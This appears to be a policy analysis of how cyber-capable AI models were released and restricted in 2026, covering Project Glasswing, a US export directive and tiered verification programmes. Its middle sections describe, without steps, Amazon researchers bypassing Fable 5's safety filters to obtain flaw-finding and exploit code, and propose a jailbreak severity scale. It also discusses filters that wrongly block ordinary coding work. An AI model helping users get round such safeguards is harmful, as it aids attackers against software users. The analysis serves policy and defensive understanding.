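The potential harm is large because so many people use the same software. A single flaw in Linux can expose a large share of the world's servers. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, as do Anterola and colleagues. If general release had raised that cost by 1%, a figure invented for illustration, the increase would have been about $417 million a month. Even a short restriction could therefore be worthwhile.

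The same model is useful to defenders, according to reports Epoch AI collected from Project Glasswing's partners. Mozilla compared Mythos Preview to an elite security researcher but reported no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year of security testing in under three weeks. These partners had chosen to work with Anthropic, and most had no reason to test the model against an older one with the same budget.

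Fort argues that defenders often need only to find and fix flaws, not build attacks. If he is right, withholding Mythos Preview did most defenders fairly little harm, because they could find flaws with models already on the market. But building an attack also helps confirm that a flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw as unexploitable if the model had not exploited it. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's skill at building attacks explains why it raises fewer false alarms, which saves maintainers a lot of work.

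### Narrow or broad access

In spring 2026, OpenAI argued for giving a broader group of vetted defenders access to advanced cyber capabilities. It launched GPT-5.5 and ran its own defensive programme, Daybreak. The case for broad access is that a short list of partners leaves out most of the people with systems to protect. When Microsoft fixes Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, but no Glasswing partner will check software a hospital wrote for itself.

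The argument for a small group is that each new member could be an attacker or have an account stolen. If each organisation carries a 0.1% risk of this, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200, and a leak is almost certain with 10,000. A developer that opens access to thousands therefore has to assume that some misuse will occur, and needs monitoring that can catch it. It makes sense to admit the makers of the most widely used software first, because they provide the most protection per account.

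The security specialist Phil Venables told Axios that companies without Mythos could still find plenty of flaws by running an existing model on their code (*Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, 2026). But attackers can use existing models too. Srsly Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open-weight models have improved so much that it no longer matters who has access to Mythos. That claim is too strong for exploiting flaws, the skill that worried Anthropic most, since even Kimi K3, released months later, exploited none of the 41 flaws in its joint British and American evaluation.

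This evidence seems to best support a narrow release followed by gradual widening, and Anthropic moved in that direction. On 2 June it announced that about 150 organisations would join the roughly 50 initial partners (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it made Project Glasswing part of a larger verification programme.

### Whether the delay worked

By June the initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Epoch AI found that the number of publicly recorded flaws of that severity at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. These figures count discoveries, not fixes. The April figure of under 1% fixed is weak evidence of how well developers were coping, because most of the reports were only weeks old.

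Anthropic also promised to publish the reports behind its cryptographic fingerprints within 135 days of telling the developer about the flaw, which meant by 20 August for a flaw reported on 7 April. Attackers could then read the details, whether or not users had installed the fix. The share of systems updated by that date would be a much better measure of Project Glasswing's success than the number of flaws found.

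Evidence about misuse is harder to interpret. If there are no known attacks with Mythos Preview, that could mean that the restriction worked, that attackers didn't need the model, or that nobody traced their attacks to it. GPT-5.5 is a rough comparison. It was weaker at developing attacks, so its uneventful launch doesn't show that a general release of Mythos Preview would have been safe. To judge the decision to restrict the model properly, investigators would need to know how many of the flaws found through Project Glasswing were later exploited, and how many of those attacks came before a fix was available.

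## The June 2026 US restrictions and the access tiers that followed

Anthropic chose which defenders received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June the US government began making such choices too, first through a voluntary programme and then, ten days later, through an order that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

### From the executive order to Fable 5's return

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer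 and officials would choose together.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models.

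The next day the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had refused an informal request earlier that day and now had 90 minutes to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the directive the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

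Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, so officials kept some influence over access after the licence requirement ended.

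OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. On 26 June it limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the administration, which had asked for the restriction (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). OpenAI said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It expected a broader release within weeks and didn't want this kind of government process to become the long-term default.

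### The reported reasons

Press reports gave two main security reasons for the June order: unauthorised access to restricted models, and safeguards on public models that users could bypass in limited cases (Homeland Security Newswire, *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*). Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported that the worry was about access by China.

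The two reasons require different evidence. The government would need something like account records to show that someone had accessed Mythos without permission, and the obvious remedy would be better account security. The capabilities of other models are largely irrelevant to that concern, because Mythos 5 was the most capable of them. A bypass of Fable's safeguards, however, matters only if it gives people help they couldn't get elsewhere. The public argument was almost entirely about the bypass, so the critics could be right about it without having addressed the concern about unauthorized access.

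Officials also complained to Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. The complaint is strange because Anthropic released its models one week after the order, when the agencies still had until the start of August to design the voluntary framework. Anthropic says it worked with the government before the launch to test Fable's safeguards.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary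 export licence applications, but the government could restrict a model with hundreds of millions of users without their approval because this kind of letter doesn't require it.

### What each side compared Fable with

Anthropic used other models already available as its baseline. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws that Fable had found for Amazon. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

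Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, used much the same baseline in an open letter. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories accepted that Anthropic's Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but argued that the models were "not uniquely good at these tasks" (Fortune, 2026). Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

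The Commerce Department's letter did not specify a baseline. The signatories took the government to be claiming that Fable provided "unique" uplift, but that was their interpretation. Officials may have worried more about what someone else could get from Fable with the same method than about what Amazon had already got.

The critics have the better case on the narrow question of foreign availability. Most of Anthropic's comparisons wouldn't count under the export rules, because OpenAI's models and Anthropic's other models are American. But Kimi K2.7 would count as a foreign source, and it matched Fable on everything in Amazon's report.

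They have less evidence about how far the bypass could go. If every model can do a task, the task can't reveal what the strongest model adds. The useful test is whether the bypass works on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. These success rates are invented:

| Task | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 with the bypass | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A hard attack, if the bypass is narrow | 5% | 5% | 60% |
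| A hard attack, if the bypass is broad | 5% | 55% | 60% |

The first row is the same whether the bypass is harmless or dangerous. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities, and that thousands of hours of testing before launch had found no "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden tasks. Both findings suggest the bypass was narrow, but outsiders have only Anthropic's summary of them.

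Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This seems to conflict with Kessler's account, since he named CAISI when asked about the government's analysis. Both accounts could be true if CAISI changed its view after 12 June, or if officials thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable.

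Very little of the underlying evidence was public. Bloomberg published the Commerce letter on 16 June, but the letter didn't explain the danger. The government did not release its risk evaluation or any evidence of unauthorised access. Anthropic named the models it had tested but did not publish the prompts or the number of attempts. On 12 June it mentioned only a few minor flaws that were already known, and on 30 June it added that Fable had written the code to exploit one. This small change is a good reason to have an independent evaluator examine such reports instead of relying on the developer's summary, although it doesn't make the bypass dangerous.

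### Whether using a model is an export

The directive also relied on an uncertain legal theory. US export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreigner in America as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a model's answer to a question counts as such a release, because the user never sees the model's parameters or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

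The government's best reply is probably that someone could transfer some of a model's abilities without its parameters through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the rules already exclude compiled software from this kind of control, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. A company sued over the directive on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the directive a week later, which left the legal question unanswered.

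The executive order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, but the Commerce Department used older export powers. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his agency had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the order's voluntary path. A developer that knows this may not feel free to decline. One person quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

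### Restricting functions instead of whole models

The June directive blocked every use of the two models, including work unrelated to security. A developer can instead block particular functions and let verified people unlock them. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 paper by the AI security company Irregular, recommends requiring verification for techniques above a certain level of difficulty. Basic techniques are easy to learn elsewhere, so blocking them prevents little harm. Most people who need expert techniques work for organisations that can confirm their identity.

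A hypothetical example shows when shutting a model down makes more sense than filtering it. Suppose security work provides 2% of the model's legitimate value. A filter that blocks 90% of that work and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else loses about 2.8% of the total value, while a shutdown loses all of it. If the filter stops 99% of the harm from misuse, a shutdown prevents only the remaining 1%, so it is worthwhile only if the total harm would be more than about 97 times the model's value. If the filter stops only half of the harm, that threshold falls to about twice the value. The case for the June shutdown therefore depended heavily on how well Fable's safeguards worked, which is why it mattered whether Amazon's bypass was narrow or broad.

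Anthropic had set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, because someone who gets slightly past the filter should still reach only harmless material. After the dispute, it trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The new filter also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

When the filter blocks a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws, so if it answers, the block has prevented almost nothing on that task. The block is useful only if it stops people from moving on to attacks that Opus 4.8 can't manage.

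Anthropic also began drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria. The last column is a rough rating of Amazon's technique, based on what Anthropic and Moussouris said about it:

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | Close to zero |
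| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it helps with | Apparently low |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn into an attack | Easy to prompt, but the user still has to build the attack |
| Discoverability | How easily other people can find the technique | Probably high |

The June draft had no rule for combining the scores. If assessors averaged them, Amazon's technique might get a moderate rating because it is easy to find and use, even though it gives attackers almost nothing new. A better rule would score capability gain first and treat the other three as reasons for urgency only when the gain is substantial. Attack-potential scores for cars have a similar problem when assessors add up factors that should be separate requirements.

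### Who may do what

OpenAI took the functional approach with GPT-6 Astra in September, when it planned a broad release even though it had designated the model Critical for cybersecurity. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that Astra had found and combined two previously unknown flaws during testing. OpenAI also has an identity-based scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for security professionals whose defensive work would otherwise trigger its safeguards.

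Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program with a single level of access for its Opus and Sonnet models. In August it widened defenders' access to Mythos 5 through security partners and offered $35 million in usage credits to open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 6 October it divided the verification program into three tiers.

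Across the two companies, a person's access depended on which of these groups they belonged to:

| | General user | Verified user | Selected partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | No access | No access without government approval | Use by about 20 approved customers |
| GPT-6 Astra, September plans | General work, with advanced cyber functions blocked | Wider defensive work later, through Daybreak Blue | Advanced cyber work for a small group of testers |
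| Claude, from 6 October | Reviewing code, fixing known problems, finding flaws in their own code | Analysing malware and confirming flaws; approved organisations may also build exploits | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure |

The tiers in Anthropic's programme differ in more than the work they permit. This is how they stood on 2 December, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

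| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of flight systems, power grids or interbank transfers |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
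| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models. In April only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview. By December a freelance researcher with a paid account could apply to use Mythos 5.2 by showing a passport and, if asked, taking a selfie. Anthropic had largely stopped restricting who could use its strongest cyber model and instead restricted what each user could do with it.

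No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or physical damage. In every tier, Anthropic keeps users' data by default to look for misuse, though some organisations have exemptions. From 15 December, even Defense Access users need a phishing-resistant login and can no longer connect software to Claude with an API key, which is a long-lived password. These login rules address account theft, one of the likelier ways for an attacker to get a verified user's privileges.

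### Refused work and verification errors

The tiers reduce the number of blocked requests for honest users but don't eliminate them. Anthropic warns that its filters may still interrupt work that a tier allows. When Astra's safeguards interrupt honest work in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through another company's software stops.

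Security firms that work for clients face further delays, because approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems and they need separate permission for each service they sell. Anthropic allows services in which the firm's staff use Claude and give the client a finished report, but as of 2 December it had not opened applications for products that let clients instruct the model themselves. This restriction makes a verified firm less likely to pass its access on to someone unverified. But it burdens small hospitals and utilities most, because they often have no security team of their own and would have to buy that help.

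Verification will admit some attackers and reject some honest applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a tier and 100 of them are attackers. If the checks reject 90% of the attackers and 5% of the honest applicants, 10 attackers get in and 495 honest applicants are turned away. Stricter checks would admit fewer attackers but turn away more honest applicants. That tradeoff is more worthwhile when a tier's functions allow more harm, so it makes sense for Anthropic to ask for more evidence at the higher tiers.

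The evidence applicants provide is imperfect. A small testing firm applying for Red Team Access may need a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates and proof of recent work. These requirements could exclude a talented newcomer and still admit an established firm with one dishonest employee. Nor does a passport show what its holder intends. Identification probably helps most by discouraging misuse, since attackers are easier to catch if Anthropic knows who they are.

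### Nationality and concentrated access

The June directive used nationality as a substitute for trustworthiness. It excluded Anthropic's foreign engineers as well as defenders in allied countries, but would not have excluded an American criminal. A foreign attacker could also have tried to use a stolen American account. Nationality might be informative if the main worry was espionage by particular governments, but the directive covered foreigners from every country.

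The restriction was also hard to apply. A company might have to check who typed a question and whether a foreign employee was using the model through other software. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to trace every tool that might send requests to the model. Lutnick's 26 June letter avoided much of this difficulty by approving whole organisations along with their foreign employees.

Anthropic's October rules contain no general exclusion by nationality. But an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page (2026) says that Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to share its access, and that Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria are better than nationality alone because they concern how a capability might reach an attacker. They could still exclude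 honest defenders in countries whose governments have broad powers to demand cooperation.

The narrowest tiers concentrate access among organisations that already have the most resources. Anthropic moved Project Glasswing's members into Specialized Access without making them reapply for current models, while it reviews each new applicant in depth with the US government. There are good reasons for caution about tools for attacking power grids, but a European electricity company that wants to test its own grid with this level of access depends on a decision made partly by the US government, with no target date.

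Access that officials or a company can withdraw quickly is also harder to rely on. In June, defenders lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours. Stamos and the other signatories argued that attackers could continue with other models while defenders lost one of their best tools. A hospital or utility that builds its security around one restricted model therefore needs a second model ready, even a less capable one.
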